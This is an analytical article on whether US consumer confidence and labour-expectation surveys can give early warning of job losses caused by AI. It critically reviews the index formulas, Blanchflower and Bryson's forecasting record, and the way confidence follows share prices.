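# Can Consumer Confidence Indices Give Early Warning of Job Losses Caused by AI?

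## What confidence indices measure and what an early warning would be

A consumer confidence index is a number computed from survey answers about present and expected economic conditions. The two main American indices come from the Conference Board, a non-profit think tank with business members, and the University of Michigan. Each organisation surveys a sample of households every month and publishes its index before the month ends. Forecasters and journalists follow both indices, partly because they come out sooner than most official statistics.

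That speed is the reason to consider confidence indices as a warning of job losses from AI. If AI starts to replace workers on a large scale, official employment data will show it late and may show some of it poorly. Households might notice earlier, since they include the people whose work is changing. They might also just repeat what they have read about AI, in which case a fall in confidence would reveal little about jobs. Much depends on the survey questions, who answers them, and what "earlier" means.

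### The two main surveys

The Conference Board began its survey in 1967 by posting a questionnaire to households every two months, and made it monthly in June 1977. Its *Consumer Confidence Survey Technical Note* (2011) gives a target of about 3,000 completed questionnaires a month. In 2021 the organisation moved from post to an online sample but kept the same questions, according to its *Update to Consumer Confidence Survey* (2021). It publishes results on the last Tuesday of each month.

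The index combines answers to five questions. Two are about current business and employment conditions, and three are about expected business conditions, employment conditions and total family income six months ahead. Respondents can give a positive, neutral or negative answer to each question. On future employment, for example, the choices are more jobs, the same number or fewer.

For each question, the statisticians divide the positive share by the sum of the positive and negative shares. They then scale the result so that its average for 1985 equals 100:

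index for one question = 100 × [positive ÷ (positive + negative)] ÷ (1985 average of the same ratio)

In a hypothetical month, 20% of respondents expect more jobs, 25% expect fewer and 55% expect no change. The ratio is 20 ÷ 45, or 0.444. If the 1985 average was 0.55, the index for that question is 100 × 0.444 ÷ 0.55, which is 80.8.

The calculation excludes the 55% who expect no change. Suppose that a few months later 40% expect more jobs and 50% expect fewer. The number of pessimists has doubled, but the index is still 80.8. The index measures the balance between people who expect more jobs and people who expect fewer, so it would not move if both groups grew by the same proportion. AI could plausibly have that effect.

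The headline Consumer Confidence Index is the simple average of the five question indices. The Present Situation Index averages the two about the present, and the Expectations Index averages the three about the future. *U.S. Consumer Confidence Index Surged in November* (Woodall's Campground Magazine, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the headline index rose 11.4 points to 103.3 and the Present Situation Index reached 132.8. Those two figures imply an Expectations Index of about 84. Because the question about future employment carries a fifth of the weight, a ten-point fall in its index lowers the headline index by only two points.

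Michigan's survey is older; George Katona founded it in 1946. University of Michigan's *Survey Description* puts the current sample at about 1,000 interviews a month. The preliminary mid-month reading uses roughly 420 interviews, according to University of Michigan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the final reading follows at the end of the month. The researchers draw households at random from postal addresses in the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia.

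The University of Michigan's *Index Calculations* gives the wording of the three questions used in Michigan's Expectations Index. They ask whether the respondent's family will be better or worse off financially in a year, whether the country will have good or bad times over the next twelve months, and whether the next five years will bring continuous good times or "periods of widespread unemployment or depression". The headline Index of Consumer Sentiment adds two questions, which ask how the family's finances compare with a year ago and whether now is a good time to buy major household items. Of the five questions, only the one about the next five years refers to jobs, giving unemployment as an example of bad times.

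Michigan also calculates its index differently. For each question, it subtracts the percentage of unfavourable answers from the percentage of favourable ones and adds 100. It then sums the five scores, divides by 6.7558 (the total for the base year, 1966) and adds 2.0 to correct for an old change in sample design. On a single question, the invented month above would score 95, and the later month with twice as many pessimists would score 90. The Conference Board's formula would give both months the same score.

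A change in survey method can move either index even when no one's opinion has changed. When the Conference Board switched survey contractors in 2011, it restated its index for November 2010 from 54.3 to 57.8, and the Expectations Index component rose by 6.3 points. *Methodological Improvements Begin with April 2024 Preliminary Release* (Hsu, 2024) explains that Michigan began moving its interviews from mobile phones to the web that April. Anyone attributing a movement of a few points to AI has to rule out causes like these first.

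### Questions closer to the labour market

Three other measures relate more directly to job loss than the headline indices do. The labour differential, which comes from the Conference Board's question on present employment, is the share of respondents who say jobs are plentiful minus the share who say jobs are hard to get. In November 2010, during the slow recovery from the 2008 financial crisis, those shares were 4.0% and 48.8%, giving a differential of −44.8 points.

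Unemployment expectations, which some economists call fear of unemployment, come from a question in the Michigan survey that is not used to calculate its index. Respondents say whether they expect more, fewer or about the same number of people to be out of work over the next twelve months, and the measure is the percentage who answer "more".

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a regional bank of the US central bank, has run the Survey of Consumer Expectations since June 2013. The survey goes online to a rotating panel of about 1,200 household heads, according to the New York Fed's *Center for Microeconomic Data*. Respondents give a percent chance from 0 to 100 instead of choosing between "more" and "fewer". They estimate the chance that the national unemployment rate will be higher in a year. Employees also estimate the chance that they will lose their job within twelve months (the job-loss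 probability), and the chance that they would find an acceptable new one within three months if they lost it now.

| Survey | Subject of the question | Looks ahead | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference Board | Business conditions | 6 months | Wider economy |
| Conference Board | Employment conditions | 6 months | Wider economy |
| Conference Board | Total family income | 6 months | Respondent's family |
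| Conference Board | Jobs plentiful or hard to get | Present | Wider economy |
| Michigan | Family finances | 1 year | Respondent's family |
| Michigan | Good or bad times | 1 year and 5 years | Country |
| Michigan | More or less unemployment | 1 year | Country |
| New York Fed | Higher unemployment rate | 1 year | Country |
| New York Fed | Losing one's job | 1 year | Respondent |
| New York Fed | Finding a new job after a loss | 3 months | Respondent |

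The University of Michigan's *Questionnaire* (2015) also includes a question about the chance that, within five years, the respondent or a spouse will lose a job they wanted to keep. That period is too long for the answers to indicate when job losses would happen.

People's expectations for the country can differ widely from their expectations for themselves. In October 2026 American households put the average chance of higher unemployment within a year at 45.3%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Households Put 45.3% Odds on Rising Unemployment, Highest Since April 2020* (2026). Yet Derby (2026) reported for Reuters, in *NY Fed survey finds Americans more worried over future jobless levels*, that the chance they gave of losing their own job had risen but was still relatively low. The 45.3% is less dramatic than the headline suggests, because a rise of any size would count and someone with no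 idea which way unemployment would go might answer 50%.

The New York Fed does not put its job-loss question to the self-employed, so a freelance translator whose clients have turned to AI cannot report this there. The question also doesn't apply to graduates who have not yet been hired. The questions in the table are about what is happening or will happen, not why. Michigan's interviewers do ask people what business news they have heard and why their finances have changed, and write down the replies. Those replies could mention AI, but the index formula does not include them.

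### What would count as early

A leading indicator is a series that tends to turn before the outcome of interest, and a lagging indicator turns after it. The lead time is the interval between a signal and the event. A false alarm is a signal with no event after it.

Whether a signal was false depends on how long we wait for the event it predicts. The Conference Board treats an Expectations Index below 80 as a sign of a coming recession, and its *US Consumer Confidence Fell Sharply in November* (2025) recorded ten straight months below that level. Almost a year later, in October 2026, American employers added 165,000 jobs and the unemployment rate was 4.1%, according to government figures that Derby cites. That looks like a false alarm, but a defender of the index could say the downturn is merely late, and nobody could refute this unless the Conference Board had set a deadline when it gave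 the warning.

People often confuse different meanings of the claim that confidence "leads". One is that it leads the stock market, though the evidence mostly suggests that it follows share prices. Confidence could still help predict job losses, since an index that trails share prices by a month could fall half a year before layoffs. But share prices would then have given the same warning sooner and for free.

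A stronger claim is that confidence falls before the job losses, so that survey answers turn gloomy while the people who will lose their jobs are still at work. Only this kind of lead would give a government or a worker time to prepare. The economists Blanchflower and Bryson argue in *The Economics of Walking About and Predicting Unemployment in the USA* that consumer expectations lead rises in unemployment in general by 6 to 18 months.

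The weakest claim is that confidence indices register job losses before official data are published. Suppose layoffs begin in March. Households report them in that month's surveys and the indices fall, while the government's count for March appears in early April. The indices show the layoffs before the official count does, but after the workers have lost their jobs. The lead over the monthly employment report is days or a few weeks, and sometimes there is none. For example, the New York Fed released its October 2026 survey on 9 November, three days after the official employment figures for October.

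The advantage looks much larger when the index is compared with slower official judgements. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation, dates American recessions. According to Blanchflower and Bryson, it took until December 2008 to announce that a recession had begun in December 2007. Economic growth for the first quarter of 2008 was first estimated at 0.15% and later revised to a fall of 0.4%. By the end of 2008, a survey that had only described the early months of the year correctly would have seemed to have predicted the recession. A fair test has to compare the index with the month in which people lost their jobs, not with the date of a later official announcement.

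### Displacement without a layoff

AI displacement here means a loss of jobs, or of hiring that would otherwise have happened, because AI does the work. The definition includes lost hiring because employers can shrink a workforce without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave or by not taking on trainees.

The unemployment rate handles this badly. It is the number of people who have no job and are looking for one, divided by that number plus everyone in work. Imagine a town with 960 people in work and 40 looking, a rate of 4.0%. Its employers normally create ten junior posts a year for school leavers. If they do so again, 970 people are in work and the rate is 3.96%. Now suppose AI does the junior work and the ten posts never open. What happens to the rate depends on what the school leavers do next:

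- If they stay in education, they are outside the calculation and the rate is 4.0%.
- If they find other jobs that would otherwise have stood vacant, at lower pay perhaps, the rate is 3.96%, exactly as if AI had changed nothing.
- If all ten search and find nothing, 50 people out of 1,010 are unemployed and the rate is 4.95%.

In every case, AI has displaced ten hires and no one has been laid off. A statistician would notice only the last case. Total employment is lower than it would have been without AI, but no one observes that alternative, so measuring this kind of displacement always requires estimating the missing hires.

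If households correctly sense that openings are disappearing, an analyst who checks their answers against the unemployment rate may count an accurate warning as a false alarm.

The question about finding a new job is probably the standard survey item best suited to detecting a drop in hiring. *Job Worries Mount, Short-Term Inflation Views Rise-NY Fed*, by Ryser, reports that the average answer fell to 43.1% in December 2025, the lowest in the history of the New York Fed's survey, while the average job-loss probability was 15.2%. That fits what Federal Reserve officials have described as a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, where people with jobs mostly keep them and people without jobs struggle to find them. AI could produce such a market, but so could high interest rates or employers' uncertainty about trade policy, and the two percentages can't show which is responsible. In October 2026,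 respondents were more hopeful than a month earlier about finding new work, but their expectation of higher national unemployment was the strongest since April 2020.

### How a perception could come before a job loss

Consumer confidence could fall before jobs are lost for at least three reasons, and these have different implications for anyone who wants early warning of job losses caused by AI.

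Workers may know things that statisticians do not. A claims handler, for example, may see that software now drafts the letters, that two colleagues left and nobody advertised their posts, and that the summer intake has been cancelled. Blanchflower and Bryson call this "the economics of walking about". People pick up information from their own dealings and those of their acquaintances, and a survey pools it. If so, a survey would add information that no published source contains. People in the affected occupations should become pessimistic first, and answers about one's own job should worsen at least as much as answers about the country.

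Respondents may instead be passing on public news. Someone reads that companies are replacing staff with AI and answers that unemployment will rise. The index then falls whether or not the article is right. Even if the article is right and the index falls before the jobs are lost, everyone who read the article already had the same warning. If respondents are repeating news, their answers should shift across all occupations at once, among plumbers as well as programmers, and shift more for the country than for themselves. The gap in October 2026 between fear for the nation and fear for one's own job fits this pattern, but it is weak evidence, because real trouble confined to a few occupations would leave most people's own jobs safe and produce a similar gap.

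Fear can also cause job losses. Households decide whether to buy cars, furniture and houses partly by what they expect to earn, and University of Michigan researchers describe how a widespread turn to pessimism leads people to postpone such purchases. Sales fall, and the sellers cut staff. Blanchflower and Bryson point out that their explanation neither requires nor excludes this effect, so both could be at work in the same downturn. In this case the index would pass the strictest test of timing, since the mood changed before anyone lost a job. But the people out of work would be car salesmen and furniture makers whose tasks AI had not taken over. They would have lost their jobs because of fear of AI, which is not AI displacement under the definition above.

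## How well consumer expectations have forecast unemployment

The strongest evidence that consumer surveys can give early warning comes from the American study by Blanchflower and Bryson. They compared the unemployment rate in each of 519 months, up to March 2022, with consumers' survey answers from twelve months earlier. Unemployment tended to be high a year after expectations had been low. The pattern appeared with the Conference Board's Expectations Index, the University of Michigan's, and unemployment expectations.

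Low expectations might simply accompany unemployment that is already high and slow to fall. To account for this, Blanchflower and Bryson used a regression, which finds the weighted combination of known quantities that best matches an outcome, and included the unemployment rate from a year earlier as one of those quantities. When two months had the same unemployment rate but Michigan's Expectations Index was ten points lower in one of them, unemployment a year after that month was on average about half a percentage point higher.

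Most of the accuracy still comes from past unemployment. Blanchflower and Bryson do not report an equation without survey answers, but their other figures imply that past unemployment alone would account for about 40% of the variation in the rate. Michigan's Expectations Index raises that to 49%, and unemployment expectations raise it to 51%. The Conference Board's index adds no detectable accuracy once both Michigan measures are included.

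The claim that expectations lead unemployment by up to 18 months rests partly on separate regressions for the eight largest states, using data from 2007 onwards. In these regressions, the Conference Board's index for a state helped predict that state's unemployment 6, 12 and 18 months later. They are also the closest the study comes to testing the "economics of walking about", an explanation that implies expectations should fall first where economic trouble starts.

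Florida, where the housing collapse hit early, partly confirms it. The state's index fell 64 points between February and December 2007, the largest drop of the eight. But February's 123.5 was the first reading in the series and may partly reflect a small sample. The index then stayed between 91 and 104 from March to August before falling to 73.9 in September. By then, Florida had lost jobs every month since April, and its unemployment rate had risen from 2.7% in January to 3.6%. The September fall therefore came after the first job losses but before most of the rise in unemployment, which reached 7.1% in November 2008. If households react to AI in the same way, a survey would miss the first people displaced but might still give warning of a larger wave of job losses.

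### The European panel

Blanchflower and Bryson (2023), in *Labour Market Expectations and Unemployment in Europe*, tested whether fear of unemployment predicts unemployment, using European Commission surveys from 29 countries between 1985 and 2022. The fear score runs from −100 to +100 and is based on whether respondents expect the number of unemployed in their country to rise or fall. After allowing for past unemployment and lasting differences between countries, they found that a 30-point rise in fear went with unemployment 0.9 percentage points higher a year later. Their earlier panel study, *The Economics of Walking About and Predicting Unemployment*, found that people's views of the national economy and of their own finances also helped predict unemployment.

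The growth in consumers' fears was a poor guide to how much unemployment would rise. During 2008 the score rose by 50 points in Germany and by 26 in Ireland. German unemployment went from 7.5% that year to 7.8% in 2009 and then fell, while Irish unemployment went from 6.8% to 12.6% and kept rising. Some of the increase in Irish pessimism may have come before 2008, which would make the comparison a little unfair.

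Results for individual countries are less consistent than the pooled result. Blanchflower and Bryson report that fear significantly predicted unemployment in 18 of the 29 countries. Their count includes Luxembourg, where more fear went with less unemployment, and France, Hungary, Portugal and Romania, which fall just short of their stated significance threshold. Without these five countries, the count is 13.

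Employers' expectations have forecast unemployment better than consumers' have. The Commission also asks industrial firms whether they will employ more or fewer people in three months' time, and Blanchflower and Bryson found that the answers predicted unemployment three months later in 23 countries. When they put firms and consumers in one equation, together with more recent unemployment figures, the weight on consumers' fear fell by about three quarters. They also describe German research by Hutter and Weber, in which the expectations of the heads of regional employment agencies improved forecasts one to six months ahead, while consumers' fear did less well over the same periods. A firm that intends to leave posts empty because software does the work knows this before its staff do, so it makes sense to ask firms too, although three months is short notice.

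Blanchflower and Bryson present the European model as accurate "out of sample", which normally means that it forecasts data not used to build it. But their test drew 1,000 random subsamples from the same 37 years and averaged the predictions. The model also contains a separate constant for each year, which captures whatever the countries had in common that year. Nobody could have known the constant for 2009 before that year was over. The close fit through the financial crisis therefore doesn't show that central banks using these methods would have spotted the crisis many months sooner, as the two economists claim. When they did forecast ahead, in January 2023, they expected unemployment to rise by more than official bodies were forecasting, but it stayed close to 6% in the European Union through that year.

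### Working the American equation

One version of the American equation uses both Expectations Indices:

unemployment rate in 12 months = 7.0358 + 0.4757 × unemployment rate now − 0.0127 × Conference Board Expectations Index − 0.0337 × Michigan Expectations Index

In February 2001, a month before a recession began, unemployment was 4.2%, the Conference Board's index was 70.7 and Michigan's was 80.8. The equation gives 7.0358 + 1.9979 − 0.8979 − 2.7230, or 5.4%. The rate a year later was 5.7%. For November 2007, again a month before a recession, the equation gives 6.2% for the following November, when the rate was 6.8%. (The text of the study swaps these last two figures; its table has them the right way round.)

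Blanchflower and Bryson then applied the equation to February 2022, when unemployment was 3.8%. It predicted 5.8% for February 2023, a rise they said would amount to a recession like other recent ones. Unemployment instead fell to 3.6%, 2.2 points below the forecast. Their state forecasts for February 2023 ranged from 6.0% in Florida to 8.1% in Pennsylvania.

Consumers' gloom accounts for less than half of the predicted 2.0-point rise in unemployment. If expectations in February 2022 had been as good as in December 2006, a fairly calm month with readings of 96.3 and 81.2, the equation would still have predicted unemployment of 4.9% a year later, a rise of 1.1 points. This is because the equation's weight on current unemployment is below one half, which pulls each forecast strongly towards the sample average, and the sample includes the very high unemployment of the early 1980s.

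The results for 2001 and 2007 are also in-sample fits rather than ordinary forecasts. Blanchflower and Bryson estimated the equation's weights from data up to March 2022, which included the unemployment rates of 2002 and 2008. A forecaster in February 2001, with only the earlier data, would have arrived at different weights. Even in sample, the equation is sometimes far off. For April 2021 it gives 10.5%, because it starts from the pandemic peak a year before, but the actual rate was 6.1%.

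The 519 months also hold much less information than 519 independent observations would, because the one-year periods overlap. A year that starts in January and one that starts in February share eleven months, so their outcomes are nearly the same. The data cover about 43 separate years and six recessions. Blanchflower and Bryson mention no correction for this overlap in their t-statistics, which compare an estimate with its uncertainty. Researchers usually treat a t-statistic above 2 as unlikely to be due to chance. As a rough adjustment, treating the data as 43 independent observations would divide every t-statistic by about 3.5, the square root of 12. The t-statistic for Michigan's index used without the Conference Board's would fall from 9.8 to 2.8. In the equation with both indices, Michigan's would fall from 4.3 to 1.2 and the Conference Board's from 2.2 to 0.6. Expectations therefore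 probably do help forecast unemployment, but their exact weights are very uncertain.

### The ten-point rule

Blanchflower and Bryson also offer a test that needs no equation. In *The Economics of Walking About and Predicting US Downturns* (2021), they state that drops of at least ten points in the expectations indices predicted every American recession since the 1980s.

Their own table of peaks and drops does not fully support this. It shows that before the recession of July 1981, the Conference Board's index dropped 8.8 points and Michigan's dropped 6.1. For the recession of February 2020, it shows drops of more than 20 points, but both indices peaked in February 2020 itself, so consumers turned gloomy after the pandemic arrived. Unemployment expectations did slightly better. The share of consumers expecting more unemployment had risen by at least eleven points by the start of each of the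 first five recessions, but by only two points in February 2020.

A more generous method dates the warning to the first month in which the index is ten points below its recent peak, even if it later recovers. This can be done for the Conference Board's index using the monthly figures in the appendix to the American study, with the highest value listed there before each recession as the peak. The table below compares the results with another signal that Blanchflower and Bryson examine, a rise of at least 0.3 percentage points in the unemployment rate in one month. They date this signal to the month before the rise, but the table dates it to the month in which the higher rate appeared.

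| Recession began | Index first ten points below peak | Lead in months | Unemployment rate jumped | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | November 1978 | 14 | January 1980 | 0 |
| July 1981 | December 1980 | 7 | May 1981 | 2 |
| July 1990 | January 1990 | 6 | July 1990 | 0 |
| March 2001 | March 2000 | 12 | January 2001 | 2 |
| December 2007 | September 2007 | 3 | December 2007 | 0 |
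| February 2020 | March 2020 | −1 | March 2020 | −1 |

On this generous reading, consumers gave between 3 and 14 months' notice of five recessions out of six, while the unemployment rate gave at most two months' notice. This lead is probably the strongest evidence in the study, but the generous reading also makes alarms easy to trigger. There was an alarm in March 2000, yet by May the index was back within half a point of its peak. A change of up to six points in Michigan's Expectations Index from one month to the next can be sampling error, so a fall of ten points over a year or more is not rare.

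Blanchflower and Bryson also don't count false alarms. They check only whether expectations dropped before each of the six recessions, so an index that fell ten points every other year would pass their test all six times. To learn how often the rule misleads, they would have to check whether a recession followed each drop.

The only drop in confidence that Blanchflower and Bryson followed forward in time was a false alarm. The Conference Board's index fell from 111.9 in March 2021 to 76.6 a year later, almost as much as it had before the 2001 recession. In autumn 2021 they wrote that the United States was "entering recession now", though they noted that employment and wage growth suggested otherwise. Unemployment fell over the following year, and even in January 2025 it was only 4.0%.

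The question about unemployment itself was less misleading in that episode. In February 2022 only 25% of Michigan's respondents expected more unemployment, against 47% when the recession began in December 2007. With this share in place of the Conference Board's index, the equation gives 5.0% for February 2023, which is too high by 1.4 points instead of 2.2. By late 2025, however, the unemployment question was giving a stronger warning than the broad indices, so its smaller error in the earlier episode is not a clear reason to watch it and ignore them.

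### November 2025 and the year after

In November 2025 the Conference Board put its Expectations Index at 63.2. The University of Michigan's *With end of shutdown and worries over high prices, consumer sentiment shows minor variation* (2025) puts Michigan's own expectations index at 51.0. It also reports that 69% of respondents expected unemployment to rise, up from 32% a year earlier, and that people's estimates of their own chance of losing a job were the highest since 2020. In Blanchflower and Bryson's data, the share expecting unemployment to rise was between 23% and 54% in the months when the six recessions began. During the financial crisis it did not reach 69% until November 2008. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives an unemployment rate of 4.5% for November 2025, revised from 4.6%.

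With these inputs, the equation gives an unemployment rate of 6.7% for November 2026 (7.0358 + 2.1407 − 0.8026 − 1.7187). This calculation is illustrative, not a forecast by Blanchflower and Bryson. The version with unemployment expectations gives 7.2%. The actual rate was 4.0% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

| Starting month | Rate then | Equation, a year on | Actual, a year on | Equation's error | Error if one assumes no change |
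|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2001 | 4.2% | 5.4% | 5.7% | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| November 2007 | 4.7% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| February 2022 | 3.8% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| November 2025 | 4.5% | 6.7% | 4.0% | 2.7 | 0.5 |

The equation predicts unemployment better than an assumption of no change where Blanchflower and Bryson already had the outcome in their data, and worse in the two cases where the outcome came later. Two genuine forecasts are too few to judge the method. However, the 2001 and 2007 comparisons favor the equation because a recession began within a month after each date, and a forecast of no change does worst at the start of a recession.

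Michigan has moved its interviews to the web since Blanchflower and Bryson estimated their weights. This could distort the calculation for 2026, because respondents might give gloomier answers online than to an interviewer. But for the equation to yield 4.0%, Michigan's index would have had to be about 79 points higher, at 130. The highest reading in the study's appendix is 108.6, from January 2000, near the end of a long boom.

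The labour force, meaning everyone in work or looking for work, has also been shrinking. Rainey reports that it lost 178,000 people in November 2026 and 1 million over the year. People who stop looking no longer count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate can fall without anyone finding a job. That seems to be roughly what happened, since a labour force a million smaller and a rate of 4.0% imply that about as many people were in work as a year earlier. If the whole million had stayed and failed to find work, the rate would have been about 4.6%, still two points below the equation's figure. Some of the decline may come from new population estimates, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics planned to bring into its household survey early in 2026 and which can shift the totals.

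People who expected higher unemployment were wrong, at least over twelve months. People who expected jobs to become scarce have more evidence on their side. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, and over the year they had added an average of 71,000 a month, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that the recent average of 47,000 a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising, by most estimates, because net immigration was close to zero. Rainey quotes one economist who called the November report "awesomely strong" and another who called it "shockingly weak". If AI is displacing workers mainly by reducing hiring, the unemployment rate is the wrong measure for an equation to predict.

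### Finding work and losing it

Unemployment can rise because more people lose jobs or because people without jobs take longer to find them. Du, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied the two separately in *Perceived Unemployment Risks over Business Cycles*, a Bank of Canada working paper. They used the New York Fed's survey questions about losing a job and finding another. Because that survey began only in 2013, they estimated the average answers back to 1978 from related answers in the Michigan survey and economic data of the time. They tested the method on two Michigan series whose real history they knew, and the estimates matched it closely, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99.

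Households judged their chances of finding work better than their chances of losing a job. Since 2013, the correlation between their average estimate of finding work and the rate at which unemployed people found jobs over the next three months was 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the longer, reconstructed series it was 0.81. For losing a job, the correlation was 0.51 since 2013 and only 0.16 in the reconstructed series. The reconstructed figures are less reliable than the observed ones, but they show the same pattern. This is mildly encouraging for early warning, because the effects of AI may well appear first as a shortage of job openings.

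Du and colleagues also tested whether households respond enough to available information. They compared households' estimates with computer forecasts of job finding and job loss for each month, which drew on about 600 data series and used only what was known at the time. When the computer's forecast changed by 10%, households' average estimate changed by about 5% for job finding and about 2% for job loss. From the start to the end of each of the four recessions since 1990, the perceived chance of losing a job rose by 16% on average, while the computer's forecast rose by 50% and the actual rate by 150%. The pandemic inflates the last figure, but the rise is still large without it.

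This is the opposite of the error in November 2025, when far too many people expected national unemployment to rise. People tend to understate the danger to their own jobs, so asking about it should raise fewer false alarms but miss more real job losses.

Averages conceal some of the response, because people who already doubt their job prospects react much more than others. Du and colleagues ranked respondents by how likely they thought they were to find work. When the computer's forecast moved by 10%, the estimate moved by about 12% for the person a quarter of the way up from the most pessimistic, but by only 2% for the person three quarters of the way up. Graduates' estimates of their chance of losing a job responded about twice as strongly as those of people who had not gone beyond high school, which would help a little with early warning if AI displaced graduates first.

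The computer forecasts also suggest a limit to what surveys can add. From the 600 series, the selection procedure often chose Michigan's questions on job news, personal finances and plans to buy durable goods as useful predictors. Yet the forecasts were only slightly more accurate than a simple extrapolation from the latest rate of job finding or job loss.

Much earlier research on household spending reached a similar conclusion. Christopher Carroll, Jeffrey Fuhrer and David Wilcox found in 1994 that Michigan's index helped to predict spending, but less so once they accounted for income and other data. Sydney Ludvigson's 2004 review concluded that confidence surveys contain information about future spending, but that much of it is also available from other economic and financial indicators. These studies examined spending rather than job loss, so they are only indirect evidence of how well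 confidence forecasts unemployment.

### The five-year question

Michigan's question about the chance of losing a job within five years has a worse record, because it is a lagging indicator. Justin Fox, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, pointed out in January 2026 that the average answer has tended to peak around the time employment starts to recover.

Fox thinks the latest rise is different because it came after several good years for workers. Recent layoffs can't explain it, so he concludes that people must be worried about the future, and that AI is probably one big reason. He notes that graduates have become the group most afraid of losing their jobs, which had happened for a sustained period only once before, after technology shares collapsed in the early 2000s. That could reflect a fear of AI, or a job market for office workers that is weak for some other reason.

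At the end of 2025, these respondents estimated the chance of losing a job by the end of 2030, so low unemployment in November 2026 does not prove them wrong.

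## What it means that confidence follows the stock market

Most studies find that consumer confidence follows share prices. If so, it may do little more than reflect earlier stock market movements, and provide no additional information about jobs. AI complicates this, since investors may bid up a company's shares because it will need fewer workers.

### Which comes first

Economists usually settle the order with a test called Granger causality. One series Granger-causes another if its past values improve forecasts of the other. Bremmer (2008), in *Consumer Confidence and Stock Prices*, sets up the test as a pair of equations, which in words are roughly:

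change in confidence = effect of past changes in confidence + effect of past changes in share prices

change in share prices = effect of past changes in share prices + effect of past changes in confidence

If the first equation forecasts clearly worse without past share prices, then share prices Granger-cause confidence. The second equation tests whether confidence Granger-causes share prices. Passing either test shows only that one series helps predict the other. Weather forecasts would pass the same test for rain, although they don't cause it.

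Bremmer ran the test on nine American share indices, and each time share prices predicted the University of Michigan's index, but not the reverse. The economists Jansen and Nahuis had already found much the same in Europe in 2003. Their study, as summarised in *Do Stock Market Returns Affect Consumer Sentiment?* (Allis and McCallig, 2007), covered 11 countries from 1986 to 2001. Share prices and confidence moved in the same direction in nine of them, with Germany the main exception. Confidence generally followed share prices within two to four weeks.

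A partial exception is Fisher and Statman's finding, reported by Bremmer, that high American consumer confidence in one month was followed by lower returns on Nasdaq and small-company shares the next month. Confidence had some predictive power here, but in the opposite direction from what one would expect if cheerful consumers pushed prices up.

The most useful American estimate comes from *Do Changes in the Stock Market Affect Consumer and Business Confidence?* (Van Zandweghe, 2019), an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. It uses monthly data from January 1978 to September 2018 and predicts each month's growth in share prices and in Michigan's index from the previous six months' growth in both. Share prices again predicted sentiment, but not the reverse. After an unexpected stock market rise of typical size, which leaves share prices about 4.5% higher, sentiment rises for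 about a year and a half.

For that last estimate, Van Zandweghe assumed that sentiment does not respond to a stock-market surprise until the following month. He needed an assumption because share prices and sentiment often move in the same month, and monthly figures cannot be used to tell which moved first. This one is doubtful, since Michigan interviews people throughout the month and Jansen and Nahuis found responses within weeks. If some households react at once, his method probably understates the early effect of share prices on sentiment. The Granger test does not rely on the assumption because it uses only past values.

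### Wealth or signal

Rising share prices could improve people's mood in two ways. They make shareholders richer, which economists call the wealth effect. Even people who own no shares may also take a rising market as a sign that the economy, and with it their pay and job security, will improve.

In *Consumer Sentiment and the Stock Market*, Otoo (1999) used individual answers to the Michigan survey to try to separate the two explanations. Her results fitted the signal explanation better but did not rule out a wealth effect. In Europe, Jansen and Nahuis found that share prices moved people's expectations for the national economy more than expectations for their own finances, which also suggests that share prices act as a signal.

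Van Zandweghe's results are consistent with this. Expectations responded more strongly to the stock market than views of current conditions did, and he points out that nearly half of American households own no shares. Small-business optimism also rose for about half a year after a stock-market surprise, even though these businesses have no listed shares.

Allis and McCallig studied Ireland from 1996 to 2006, when many people there worked for American technology companies such as Intel and Dell. When Irish share prices rose 10%, the expectations index rose nearly 5% a month later. The index of current conditions rose about 2% in the same month as share prices, with no clear change after that. Allis and McCallig suggest that employees feared a falling market would bring job cuts. But many employees also held shares or options in their employers, so the wealth effect may be unusually strong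 here.

Another possibility is that investors and households react to the same economic news at different times. Investors react within minutes, while most households hear the news later, from a newspaper or a worried manager. Confidence would then follow the market even if nobody in the survey knew what the market had done. A model with only share prices and sentiment can't distinguish this from households treating share prices as a signal about the economy.

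### Behind share prices, ahead of jobs

A confidence index that follows share prices can still fall well before layoffs, because employment lags share prices too. A company's share price can fall in an afternoon, but the company may take months to cancel projects and dismiss staff.

Confidence surveys therefore add to early warning only if they improve forecasts of job losses that already use share prices. The direct test is to forecast unemployment from past unemployment and past share prices, then add confidence and see whether the errors shrink. Blanchflower and Bryson's equation contains no share prices, so some of the accuracy they attribute to consumers may come from the stock market. Du and colleagues' computer forecasts, which could draw on hundreds of series besides the surveys, come closer to this test, but they barely beat a simple extrapolation.

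Confidence's failure to predict share prices is also weak evidence that it can't predict jobs, which adjust much more slowly. If consumers did know something useful about the economy, traders would act on it as soon as the survey came out, so the survey would no longer help predict next month's prices. Consistent with this, Bremmer found that share prices moved with unexpected changes in confidence but not with changes that could be forecast.

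Confidence also follows the market only loosely. In Allis and McCallig's Irish data, share prices in the current and previous month account for only about 11% of the monthly variation in confidence. The rest may be sampling error or worry about food prices, but some of it could reflect information that investors lack.

Consumers might add judgement about which market falls matter. Ferrer, Salaber and Zalewska (2014), in *Consumer confidence indices and stock markets' meltdowns*, compared two crashes of similar size in 12 European Union countries and the United States, one after the collapse of internet shares in 2000 and the other during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. In Europe, the usual link between share prices and confidence disappeared during the first crash, which they say caused no strong economy-wide downturn there, but held during the second, which did. In the United States,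 where a slowdown followed both crashes, the link did not weaken significantly in the first.

If European consumers ignored a stock market fall that was mostly in technology companies, their survey answers would have helped a forecaster who otherwise had only share prices. But two crashes are a small sample, and growth in the euro area slowed after 2000, so the contrast is less clear than Ferrer and colleagues suggest.

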